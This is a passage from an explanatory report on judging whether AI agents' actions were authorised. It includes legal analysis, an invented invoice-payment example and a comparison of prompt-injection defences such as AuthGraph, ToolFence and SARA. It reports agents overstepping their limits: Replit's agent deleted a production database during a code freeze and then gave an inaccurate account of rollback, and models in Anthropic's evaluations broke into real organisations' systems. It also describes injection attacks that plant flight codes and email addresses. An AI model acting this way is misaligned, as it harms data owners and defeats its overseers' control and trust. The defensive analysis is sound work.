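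In one case, an alert showed Python contacting a malicious address, but the logs had no record of Python running the script responsible. SherAgent identified the script from its name in the text of a command, found that somebody had renamed it from a document file, and traced that file to a downloaded archive. A method that only followed recorded links would have stopped at Python or led to a harmless system process.

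The researchers compared SherAgent with three academic systems and the language-model tool that a large internet company's security team had been using. They ran the two language-model systems three times. A system succeeded if it found the correct point of entry.

| System | Successes in 125 cases with missing data | False successes in 25 unsolvable cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SherAgent | 110 to 113 | 2 to 3 |
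| Company's earlier tool | 65 to 74 | 17 to 22 |
| OCR-APT | 26 | 25 |
| ATLAS | 9 | 25 |
| DepImpact | 0 | 8 |

The unsolvable cases put the earlier tool at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked ones in which it had already reported a false success. SherAgent succeeded in 94% of the cases where a link between events was missing, but in only 78% of those where the log lacked a whole file or process. Its three runs gave identical results in 88.5% of cases, so roughly one investigation in nine could produce a different result if repeated.

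In live use, SherAgent processed 53,849 alerts, and staff who checked 980 of them found a success rate above 96%. An investigation cost less than $0.10 and took under four minutes. Of the failures the researchers analysed, expired logs caused 62%, irrelevant search results 34% and unfounded judgements by the model 4%. Keeping logs longer would therefore probably help more than using a better model. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, and no outside group has reported repeating the tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant misleading text in the commands the model reads.

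SherAgent's success rate measures only whether it found the right starting point, so a successful result may still include unsound links. Finding the starting point is often enough for a security team that needs to fix a vulnerability quickly, but an investigator who may have to tell an employee or a court what an agent did needs evidence for each link.

### Dividing the work

Ordinary programs should convert timestamps, pair calls with results, match identifiers that the receiving system issued, follow recorded links between sessions, and list any records left over. They give the same answer every time and can be written to return "unresolved" when a link is missing. Somebody still has to test them, because a harness update may change the log format.

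A language model is better suited to the remaining work. It can suggest which session might explain an unmatched email, interpret a long shell command, or propose a search that nobody had thought of. The model should cite the records it relies on for each suggestion, and a program should check that those records exist and contain the stated values. A person then has to decide whether the records support the conclusion.

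For line 6, a model might search dozens of transcripts and suggest the sub-agent that was summarising the supplier's thread as the source. A program can then check whether the result of `c9` contains `m-82`. If the result of `c9` is missing, the sub-agent is still a plausible source, but the report should list the email as unmatched.

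## What makes an action authorised

The employee had asked only for a summary, but the sub-agent sent a message to an outside address. The mail server accepted the message because the assistant's account had permission to send.

An action can be unauthorised even if the system allowed it, because a system enforces only the limits that somebody has turned into settings. Many other limits exist only in a policy document, a chat message or another company's terms of use. Proof that every call used a valid token and succeeded doesn't show whether the agent stayed within those other limits.

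### Five tests

The different kinds of authority are easier to keep apart if the investigator asks five questions about each action:

1. Permission: did the execution identity have permission to do it?
2. Policy: did the organisation's rules allow it?
3. Mandate: did it fall within what the user, or anyone else entitled to instruct the agent, had asked for or allowed?
4. Approval: if the action needed someone's approval, did that person approve this exact action?
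5. Owner's consent: did the owner of the affected resource agree to it?

Policy and mandate often conflict. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the organisation prohibits, and that an organisation may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. If company policy bars an employee from the payroll file, her request for it doesn't change the policy, even if the agent's account can open the file.

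The last test matters most when an agent acts on systems outside the organisation. A company can consent to changes in its own files, normally through its policies, but nobody there can consent on behalf of a supplier or a stranger whose server the agent reaches.

Each answer is "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". To combine them, leave out any test that doesn't apply, count yes as 1, "cannot be determined" as ½ and no as 0, and take the lowest score:

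`verdict = min(permission, policy, mandate, approval, consent)`

An action is authorised only if every applicable answer is "yes". A single "no" makes it unauthorised. If no answer is "no" but some are unknown, the action stays undetermined until somebody finds the missing evidence.

The report should always name the test that the action failed. If an administrator has removed the assistant's permission to send replies, and the assistant then tries to send one that the employee has approved, the attempt fails the permission test but passes the mandate test. Calling it only "unauthorised" would suggest that the assistant had defied the employee.

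### An invoice run

An accounts clerk at an invented company tells the office assistant: "Pay the invoices due this week and email confirmations; delete nothing." Her job entitles her to order supplier payments. The company has four relevant rules:

- Payments above £5,000 need the finance manager's approval.
- Before the first payment to a new bank account, a member of staff must phone the supplier to confirm the number.
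- Nobody may forward company mail automatically to an outside address.
- Staff may remove duplicate invoices.

The assistant then takes six actions. It looks up Alder Printing in the company's supplier file, pays Alder £1,840 to the account listed there, and emails Alder a confirmation. It pays Birch Catering £6,200, using an account number that appears only in an email attachment. It creates a rule that forwards incoming supplier mail to an outside address. Finally, it deletes a duplicate invoice from a folder that Alder owns and shares with the company.

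| Action | Permission | Policy | Mandate | Approval | Owner's consent | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay Alder, account on file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Authorised |
| Pay Birch, account from the attachment | Yes | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| Look up Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes, implied | Not needed | Yes | Authorised |
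| Email Alder a confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes, implied | Authorised |
| Create the forwarding rule | Yes | No | No | Not applicable | No | Unauthorised |
| Delete the duplicate | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Cannot be determined | Unauthorised |

The agent's permissions allowed all six actions, so a reviewer who checked only cloud and mail permissions would have found nothing wrong with any of them, including the forwarding rule.

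The Birch payment is the hardest to judge. Staff normally phone suppliers about new accounts, but the phone log for that day is missing, so nobody can tell whether the company followed its policy. Whether the payment was within the assistant's mandate depends on whose account it was, because the clerk asked the assistant to pay Birch, not whoever had written the attachment. The finance manager clicked "approve", but the saved record contains only Birch's name and the amount, so it doesn't show whether she saw the account number. The money belonged to the company, and whether it consented depends on those same missing facts.

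Birch can settle part of this by saying whether the account is its own. If it says no, the payment fell outside the mandate and the verdict becomes "unauthorised". If the account is Birch's, the payment passes the mandate test, but the phone call and the approval remain in doubt. The money reaching Birch would not show that anyone had checked the number.

The deletion was unauthorised even though company policy allowed it, because the clerk had set a narrower limit and had the right to do so. It is unclear whether Alder minded, since sharing a folder with a customer who can delete files is not quite the same as agreeing that the customer may delete them. The deletion was unauthorised either way, but the company should still tell Alder about it.

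Actions that each comply with a policy can violate it when combined. If the assistant had paid Birch in two instalments of £3,100, neither would have needed approval, although together they exceed the £5,000 limit. Tallam describes a similar problem in which an agent is entitled to read each of two datasets, but combining them reveals something the user has no right to know. In one study that Tallam cites, attacks that split a request into harmless-looking subtasks violated policy 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The investigator should therefore apply the policy test to each action and then to related actions as a group.

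### Implied steps and vague requests

The clerk never told the assistant to look up a supplier, but it is reasonable to treat the look-up as part of her request because the assistant needed the account number to pay. American agency law governs people who act for others. Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that an agent's authority under this law extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", where the principal is the person the agent acts for.

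The forwarding rule fails that standard because the assistant could pay every invoice and send every confirmation without it. The deletion comes closer to meeting it, since removing a duplicate could prevent a double payment, but an implied step can't override an express limit. The assistant could instead have avoided paying twice by skipping the duplicate and telling the clerk.

A necessary step can also be carried out in an excessive way. To pay Alder, the assistant needed to look up that supplier's bank details. Exporting the entire supplier file to find them would have gone beyond what the task required, even though both actions could be described as "looking up a supplier".

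Even a request that looks clear can be vague in some cases. "Due this week" might or might not include an unpaid invoice that was due last Friday. The clerk's earlier requests and the way staff normally use the phrase could help the investigator interpret it. The investigator should ask her what she meant before telling her which invoices the assistant paid, because people find it hard to recall their intentions accurately once they know the outcome.

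If both readings of the instruction remain reasonable, the right answer to whether the mandate covered the action is "cannot be determined". The investigator may still make a finding about the assistant's conduct, such as that it should have asked which reading was meant. Paying an overdue invoice a few days before the clerk intended may do little harm. But if the assistant was asked to "tidy up" a folder of contracts, one reading leads to permanent deletion, and it could easily have asked first.

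### Withdrawn instructions

Suppose the clerk types "hold the Alder payment" at 10:15:04. The harness receives the message at 10:15:05, sends the payment at 10:15:07, and includes her message in its next request to the model at 10:15:09, so the model had no chance to take the withdrawal into account before the payment went out. Whether the payment was still authorised depends on which of these times the investigator treats as the moment of withdrawal.

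For human agents, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a withdrawal of authority as effective when the agent has notice of it. The closest equivalent here is probably when the message reached the harness. The harness could have stopped the pending payment, and a company shouldn't gain extra authority because its software was slow to pass on a message. On this view, the payment fell outside the mandate, and the fault was in the harness. The report should give all the times, so that readers can apply a different cut-off if they prefer.

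Removing a permission can also take effect late. Access tokens often remain valid for a fixed period, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that compares tokens limited by time with tokens limited by number of uses. If an agent makes v calls per second and a token remains valid for T seconds after somebody withdraws the authority behind it, the agent can make up to

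`v × T`

unauthorised calls. At five calls per second and 60 seconds, that is 300 calls, all of which pass the permission test. A token that works for at most n operations limits the damage to n, however fast the agent runs. An investigator should therefore compare each call with the time of the withdrawal and not only with the token's expiry.

An instruction can also drop out of the text the model receives without anyone withdrawing it, for example if the harness's summary of a long session omits the clerk's "delete nothing". Her limit still applies, because the mandate depends on what she said, not on what the software kept. The omission would help explain the deletion but wouldn't authorise it.

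### What an approval covers

An approval covers the action as the approver saw it. If the finance manager's screen showed "Pay Birch Catering £6,200?" but no account number, she approved a payment to Birch, not a transfer to a new account whose number came from an attachment. For the approval test, the investigator needs the text of the approval request, the tool call that the harness ran, and any changes to the arguments between the request and the call.

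Whether an approval covers an action depends partly on whether the approver lacked a relevant fact or ignored it. If the screen showed the account number beside a warning that it was new, and the manager clicked without reading, her approval stands. The company may have a training problem, or so many approval requests that nobody reads them. If the screen left the number out, the approval doesn't cover it, and the screen's designer is a better subject for the investigation than the manager.

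An approval also doesn't cover an action that the agent misdescribed in its own approval request. A manager who approves "remove temporary files" has not approved deleting a customer database, even if the harness attached the actual command to the request in a form she couldn't read.

Many harnesses let a user choose "always allow" for a tool. This removes the prompt for later calls, but it rarely settles whether the user agreed to all of them. A clerk who selects "always allow" when the assistant emails a supplier has probably agreed to routine confirmations, but not to letting it send the customer list to a stranger. Choosing "always allow" satisfies the approval test only if the policy lets staff approve whole classes of action in advance, and the mandate test still applies to each email.

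### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a platform that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live records, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. His screenshots showed messages from the agent stating that it had run a database command despite his instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

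The agent had technical permission, since the deletion succeeded. On Lemkin's account, the action failed the other four tests. He ran the project, so his freeze both set the policy and limited the agent's mandate. The freeze required his approval for each change, and he hadn't given it. The data belonged to his business, and he objected as soon as he found out. Any one of these four failures would have been enough to make the deletion unauthorised.

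Some widely repeated details of the story have weaker support. Many headlines repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but this was only its own account after the event. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, and he later found that he could. The posts contain selected screenshots, not a full transcript, so outsiders can't check where the freeze instruction appeared in the model's input.

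Lemkin complained that the platform gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze existed only as text, which the model could fail to follow. Masad announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Both measures turn a limit in the agent's mandate into a limit on its permissions. With either in place, the same command should fail and leave an error in the log.

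### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

In the Replit case, the person who gave the instructions also owned the data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the instructions came from someone other than the owner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

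The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

| Model | What it did to real systems | What its reasoning text said | Did it stop? |
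| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company | Considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation | No |
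| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real | Yes |

The permission test is hard to apply here. The models had no accounts of their own on the target systems and got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and software flaws, so the systems allowed access that nobody had granted. The policy test is clearer, even though the prompts didn't mention real companies, because Anthropic intended the test environments to be sealed off from the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that they weren't.

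Whether the instructions authorised the attacks is debatable. Anthropic considers the attacks in line with the task, because the task was to attack an external system and the instructions didn't prescribe a method. But the prompt described a simulation, and an instruction to attack simulated machines doesn't obviously extend to real ones. This objection is stronger if the model's reasoning recognised the target as real. In two of the Opus runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, although the prompt hadn't said so.

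The owners' consent is much easier to assess. The organisations didn't know about the tests, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could authorise an attack on its own test machines, but not on another company's servers, however it worded its prompt. All the breaches were therefore unauthorised.

The Mythos case shows that implied consent can be narrow. The security company's scanner routinely installed packages from PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and checked them for malware. By running the scanner, the company had agreed to receive unknown packages, but not to let one of them collect its passwords and send them elsewhere.

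Responsibility depends partly on what the model had been told. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it also says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in the lengths it went to. To publish the package, that model registered an email account and tried to get money for a phone number. Anthropic has a stake in this question, and at the time of its report it was discussing an outside review with METR. The affected companies did not consent, whatever an outside review might find. The research model's earlier access was also unauthorised, even though the model later decided to stop.

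### Authorised access under US law

An action can be unauthorised without being illegal. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Violations can lead to prosecution or a civil claim, but courts have interpreted "unauthorised" access more narrowly than most employers would.

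The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search, although his department's policy forbade searches for such purposes. Wu explains that, on the Court's reading, a person "either can or cannot access a computer system", or a particular area within it. The sergeant could access the database, so he hadn't exceeded his authorised access by searching it for a bad reason. The Court worried that a broader reading would make a vast amount of everyday computer use a crime.

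The sergeant passed the permission test and failed the policy test, but only the permission test mattered under the CFAA. The forwarding rule in the invoice case may be similar. It broke the company's policy and the clerk's instructions, but the company had given the assistant's account access to those mail settings. *Van Buren* makes it hard to describe that as computer hacking by the clerk. The decision left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access under the CFAA, or whether contracts and written policies can count too.

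It is harder to decide whether an agent's action is authorised when the user permits it but the website does not. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court ruled that a website may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised access. The company needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

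### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity chose not to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

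Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge considered the assistant's access unauthorised by Amazon, even if the user had permitted it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of the statute (McCarthy, *Ninth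 Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It applied similar reasoning to California's computer-access law.

The court decided only who was accessing Amazon, not whether the access was authorised, so the ruling did not establish that a user may authorise an agent that a website forbids. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Wu points out that the judges also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing the site. Many agents now run on their provider's servers instead of the user's computer, so the ruling may not protect them.

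Supporters of the ruling argue that people should be able to choose the software they use with their own accounts. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers the ruling legally and technically correct because users operate the assistant. The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for asking an agent to shop.

Amazon also has a reasonable argument, since it owns the servers and had stated its objection plainly. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks why the law shouldn't support such a clear preference. He writes that website owners need to be able to exclude visitors so they can fend off attacks, but that they also tend to claim more control than they need. He sees no easy answer, and notes that the ruling leaves users exposed to claims against them too.

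Wu proposes a rule that depends on what the agent did, not where it ran. A court would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right of access. The presumption would fail if the provider used the session for its own ends, such as a separate commercial project. One advantage is that the rule would still work if the software were redesigned. But the website can't see what the user asked for, so it would often have to sue to find out whose purpose the access served. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reached its servers and obtain the rest during the lawsuit. The proposal also does little for a website that objects to the tool itself, because Wu regards a block on a user's choice of software as a restriction like those in terms of service.

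On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes a shift from hacking law towards contract law.

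At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). This ruling doesn't mean that Amazon has proved those claims.

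Amazon has blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the users had accepted. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords. If a customer asked Muse to buy something after such a notice, the purchase would pass the mandate test but fail the test of the owner's consent. It is unsettled whether the purchase would also breach the CFAA.

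An investigation of a similar dispute should therefore establish where the agent's requests came from, whether it identified itself, and what the user had asked it to do. It should also record any notice from the website, the date of the notice, and who received it. If the provider kept data from the session, the investigator should find out what it used the data for.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

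British law refers to consent more directly. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to data is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control that kind of access and don't have consent from somebody who is. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain such access. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or its data, or is reckless about doing so. Under both sections, the person must know at the time that the access or act is unauthorised.

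UK courts have looked beyond what a system technically permits. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Government of the United States*, a 1999 extradition case, an American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but was supposed to open only those assigned to her. The House of Lords held that authority to view some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. For an agent with a broad account and a narrow task, this ruling is closer to the mandate test than the gate test in *Van Buren* is.

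In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court accepted that anyone who runs a mail server ordinarily gives implied consent to receiving email, but said that this consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. Such consent easily covers the confirmation sent to Alder in the invoice case. It might not cover thousands of copies sent by an agent stuck in a loop, although the clerk could hardly know that this was happening.

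It is unclear how the Act applies to a customer's agent on a website that forbids agents. The outcome could depend on who is "entitled to control access" to the customer's account pages. The customer decides who gets her password, which suggests that her consent might be enough. But the website's operator runs the servers and sets the conditions for using them, which suggests that it might not be.

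The knowledge requirement could matter just as much. In the Anthropic incidents, the affected organisations had not consented, so the access fits the Act's description of unauthorised. But a prosecutor would also have to prove what a person knew, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines could reach the internet. A model's reasoning text could have given a person that knowledge only if somebody was reading it at the time, so the investigator needs to find out who was monitoring the run and when they first saw signs that the targets were real.

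## Checking actions against the request by machine

The invoice run had six actions, so applying the five tests to each took thirty answers. An agent in regular use can make thousands of tool calls a week. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 10,000 calls would need about 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A program therefore has to sort the calls first so that people can concentrate on the ones it flags.

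Researchers have mostly built software of this kind to stop prompt injection while an agent is working. The software intercepts each tool call, compares it with the user's request, and blocks calls that the request doesn't support. An investigator can make the same comparison on a transcript after an incident.

### From blocking calls to reading old logs

An investigator has some advantages over a blocker, which has to decide before the call runs. The investigator can also use later evidence, such as the mail server's log, a supplier's reply, or a second payment that shows the first was an instalment. Speed matters less, so the investigator can use a slower model or repeat a check several times.

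The main disadvantage of checking afterwards is that the original context may be missing. A blocker receives the user's request, the tool list and every tool result as the agent works. By the time of an investigation, the record of the request may have expired, masking may have hidden the account numbers, and the tool list may need rebuilding from old settings. If the request is gone, the program has nothing to compare the calls with and should return "cannot be determined".

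A blocker also changes the run it is checking, because when it refuses a call, the agent gets an error and may try something else. In a log where every call went through, one unauthorised payment may have led to ten more calls, and each of those needs its own verdict. The published scores for the three methods below come from tests of the methods as blockers, so they are only a rough guide to how well the methods would separate authorised from unauthorised calls in old logs.

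### The dual-graph method

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a method that draws one graph of what the agent did and another of what the user's request allowed. A graph here is a set of items joined by arrows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the itinerary to a calendar. An attacker has added text to a hotel listing that tells the agent to use the flight code `EVIL-123` and open a page on the attacker's website. The method then works like this:

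1. A model called the graph builder reads the whole transcript and draws the graph of the run. The items are the user's instructions, the tool results, the agent's choices, and any conclusions in between. The arrows show which information led to which choice.
2. A separate model, the planner, receives only the user's request and the tool catalogue. It lists the tools it expects the agent to use, in order, and states where the value of each important argument may come from.
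3. A program takes the tool calls from the graph of the run and steps through them alongside the plan.
4. When a call doesn't match the plan, a model usually decides whether it is a harmless extra step, the result of a skipped step, or suspicious. Here it accepts `check_calendar` and flags `fetch_webpage`. If the plan has run out and the tool isn't on the authorised list, the program flags the call without asking a model.
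5. The checker compares each argument with its permitted sources. The flight code has to come from the flight search, which returned only `FL-456` and `FL-789`, so the checker flags `EVIL-123`.

The last step would catch the false code even though the user did ask for a flight and the agent used the right booking tool. The planner chooses between three rules for an argument's source:

| Rule | Where the value may come from | How the checker tests it |
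| --- | --- | --- |
| `user_prompt` | The user's own text | A model compares the two |
| `observation_direct` | An exact item, such as an address or file number, in the results of a named tool | A text search, then a model if the search fails |
| `observation_nl` | Something the agent worked out from a named tool's results, such as a summary | A model judges whether it follows |

Another setting, `any`, turns the check off for values the user left open. The planner is supposed to give a rule for every important argument of a tool that sends, changes or deletes something. If it leaves out a rule, the checker silently skips that argument.

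The planner doesn't receive the hotel listing, so the listing can't influence the plan. This isolation also helps an investigator, because a planner without information about how the incident ended can't judge the request with hindsight. The investigator should give it only the request and the tool list from the day of the incident.

The planner can't fully plan a task such as "reply to the urgent emails" before reading the emails, so it marks a point at which it will look at the tool results and extend the plan. This is the one gap in its isolation, because those results can contain an attacker's text. To limit the damage, a program rejects any new step that uses a tool outside a list the planner wrote before seeing them.

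Wang and colleagues use the graph of the run only for its list of calls. They look for argument values in the original tool results, because the graph builder reads the attacker's text and may draw false arrows as a result. An investigator who has a good transcript can take the calls from the transcript instead of a graph.

The example also doesn't seem to match the instructions in the paper's appendix for the model that checks arguments. The model must pass a value unless it can quote, from the permitted tool's results, an injected instruction demanding that value. It may not reject a value merely because it can't trace it. Read literally, these instructions would let `EVIL-123` through once the text search had failed, because the injected line is in the hotel results and the model is given only the flight results. The software may treat exact codes differently from other values, but anyone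 adapting the method should test this case.

A tool that blocks actions needs a lenient rule, or it would stop a lot of legitimate work. An investigator can be stricter, because checking an untraceable account number in an old log takes only a few minutes. It makes sense to list untraceable values as a separate category.

### When the user points to a document

Users sometimes tell an agent to do whatever an email or file says. Wang and colleagues treat this as the user's decision to trust the document, and their method does not cover the consequences.

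They extend the same reasoning to narrower requests. In one of their cases, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has altered the file there, so the agent invites `trustme@gmail.com`. The agent would have used the same tools in the same order and taken the address from the same file if nobody had altered it, so AuthGraph can't tell the two runs apart.

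Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent didn't exceed its authority is harder to accept, because the user asked it to invite Alice and it invited the attacker instead. By the mandate test, the invitation was unauthorised for the same reason that a payment to a false Birch account would be. When AuthGraph passes such a call, the investigator knows that the address came from the file the user named, but still has to find out whether it was Alice's.

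Telling an agent to follow a document widens what it is authorised to do, but not without limit. An employee who tells the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's welcome email has probably authorised it to fill in the supplier's form, but not to send the supplier the payroll file. The investigator needs the version of the document that the agent read, because someone may have changed it since.

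In the tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the user explicitly trusted a tool result in about 40% of tasks. AuthGraph missed the attack in 2 of 60 samples because of this trust, and Wang and colleagues left those two samples out of their published scores.

### ToolFence and SARA

*ToolFence* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also turns the user's request into permissions before the agent reads anything else. A permission for a payment might require the recipient to come from `bill.txt` and the amount to come from the request. A fixed program checks each call against these permissions, so most calls don't need a model's judgement.

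If no permission covers a call, a model may grant a new type of permission or judge that one call. To help it judge the call, software labels the source of each argument:

- `user`, if the value appears word for word in the request
- `tool`, with the tool's name, if the value appears in that tool's output
- `model`, if it appears in neither

The judge accepts a `tool` label only if the user asked the agent to get that kind of value from that source. For an important argument, such as a recipient, it normally treats a `model` label as a reason to refuse.

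An investigator could add these labels to a transcript with only a text search, without using the judge. Sorting by label would then put payments to accounts the user never mentioned at the top of the list. But a strict text search makes mistakes too. If the clerk wrote "£1,840" and the call contains `1840.00`, the search would wrongly label the amount `model`.

SARA, the method in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), records whether a value first reached the agent as part of an instruction, which neither AuthGraph's rules nor these labels do. A model reads each tool result separately and looks for text that suggests an action, such as a line asking for a copy of a report to be sent to a certain address. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. When the model finds such text, SARA records the suggested action and values, and reviews later calls that would have real effects.

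In that review, SARA classifies each argument as bound to the user, bound to history, a safe default or unsupported. "History" means earlier calls that were authorised and succeeded. So if the user asks for a report and the agent finds its file number by searching, that number can count as supported even though the user never typed it.

A value doesn't become authorised by appearing again. Suppose an injected line contains an outside address, the agent saves it as a contact, and an hour later it emails the report to that contact. A rule that accepts any address from the contact list would allow the email, but SARA would still trace the address to the injected line. This could be especially useful for saved records, where an investigator may see the address in the contact list first and look no further.

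SARA and AuthGraph both exclude requests to carry out whatever a document says. But SARA includes requests that specify the operation and its target and leave only the details to a document. Alice's invitation appears to fall within SARA's scope, although it is outside AuthGraph's.

### Test results

The benchmarks measure how often an attack succeeds and how often the agent finishes the user's task. AgentDojo, which supplied the banking runs in Yun and colleagues' reading experiments, also covers travel, office work and Slack. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records, so the harmful step comes only after a series of normal ones.

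| Method | Agent's model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with the method | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AuthGraph | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 40%, 1% | 79%, 76% |
| AuthGraph | GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 39%, 2% | 53%, 51% |
| AuthGraph | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 52%, 2% | 50%, 37% |
| ToolFence | GPT-4.1-mini | AgentDojo | 22.3%, 0% | 74.5%, 72.3% |
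| ToolFence | GPT-4.1-mini | AgentLAB | 78.4%, 20.1% | 70.3%, 69.3% |

SARA let at most 0.63% of attacks succeed in its four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls the amount of useful work SARA preserved "competitive".

All three methods stop most attacks in these tests, but the figures don't show which is best, because each group tested its own method and used different models and attacks. The set-up can change the results considerably. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL, an older defence, completed 53% of tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests and 70.5% in an earlier version of the ToolFence paper. That gap of more than 17 points is much larger than the 3 points that AuthGraph lost on the same benchmark.

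The studies may also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In SARA, an attack counts as successful only if it causes an unauthorised effect outside the agent, and reading something doesn't normally qualify. Li and colleagues note in the ToolFence paper that one of AgentDojo's Slack attacks counts as successful as soon as the agent opens the attacker's web page.

The most useful figure for sorting old logs is the share of legitimate calls that a method wrongly flags, which Wang and colleagues do not report. The number of completed tasks is a poor substitute because an agent may finish its task despite a wrongly refused call, or fail for an unrelated reason. In a separate test, ToolFence admitted 1.75% of unauthorised proposals and refused none of the legitimate ones.

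A test with no false alarms is encouraging, but less so if the test is small. If a method wrongly flags none of n legitimate calls, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about `3 / n`, so a rate of 1% is possible even after 300 calls without a false alarm.

### Fixed rules on 694 banking runs

The simulated banking runs that Yun and colleagues used for their reading experiments came from a larger set. They had planned 696 runs, of which 694 finished, and had classified every one by fixed authorisation rules:

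| Type of run | Completed | Incident | No incident | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 48 | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| Injected instruction | 216 | 10 | 123 | 83 |
| Injected instruction that also asked the agent to conceal it | 216 | 8 | 130 | 78 |
| Attack meant to shift the blame to a harmless source | 214 | 4 | 115 | 95 |
| Total | 694 | 23 | 394 | 277 |

The rules left 40% of the runs unresolved. Attacks don't explain this, because the rules also couldn't settle 116 (44%) of the 262 runs without an attack. Those 262 were the 48 clean runs and the 214 blame-shifting runs, in which the attack never reached the agent.

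The same 262 runs produced five incidents. In each, either the agent did something unauthorised without any prompting from an attacker, or the rules misclassified a legitimate action. The totals don't show which, so somebody would have to read the transcripts.

The incident rate is 3.3% if every unresolved run was harmless and 43% if every one was an incident. The true rate is probably much closer to 3.3%, but a report that gives only that figure omits the roughly 40% of runs that the rules couldn't classify. The report should give separate counts of incidents, harmless runs and unresolved runs.

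### What the checks miss

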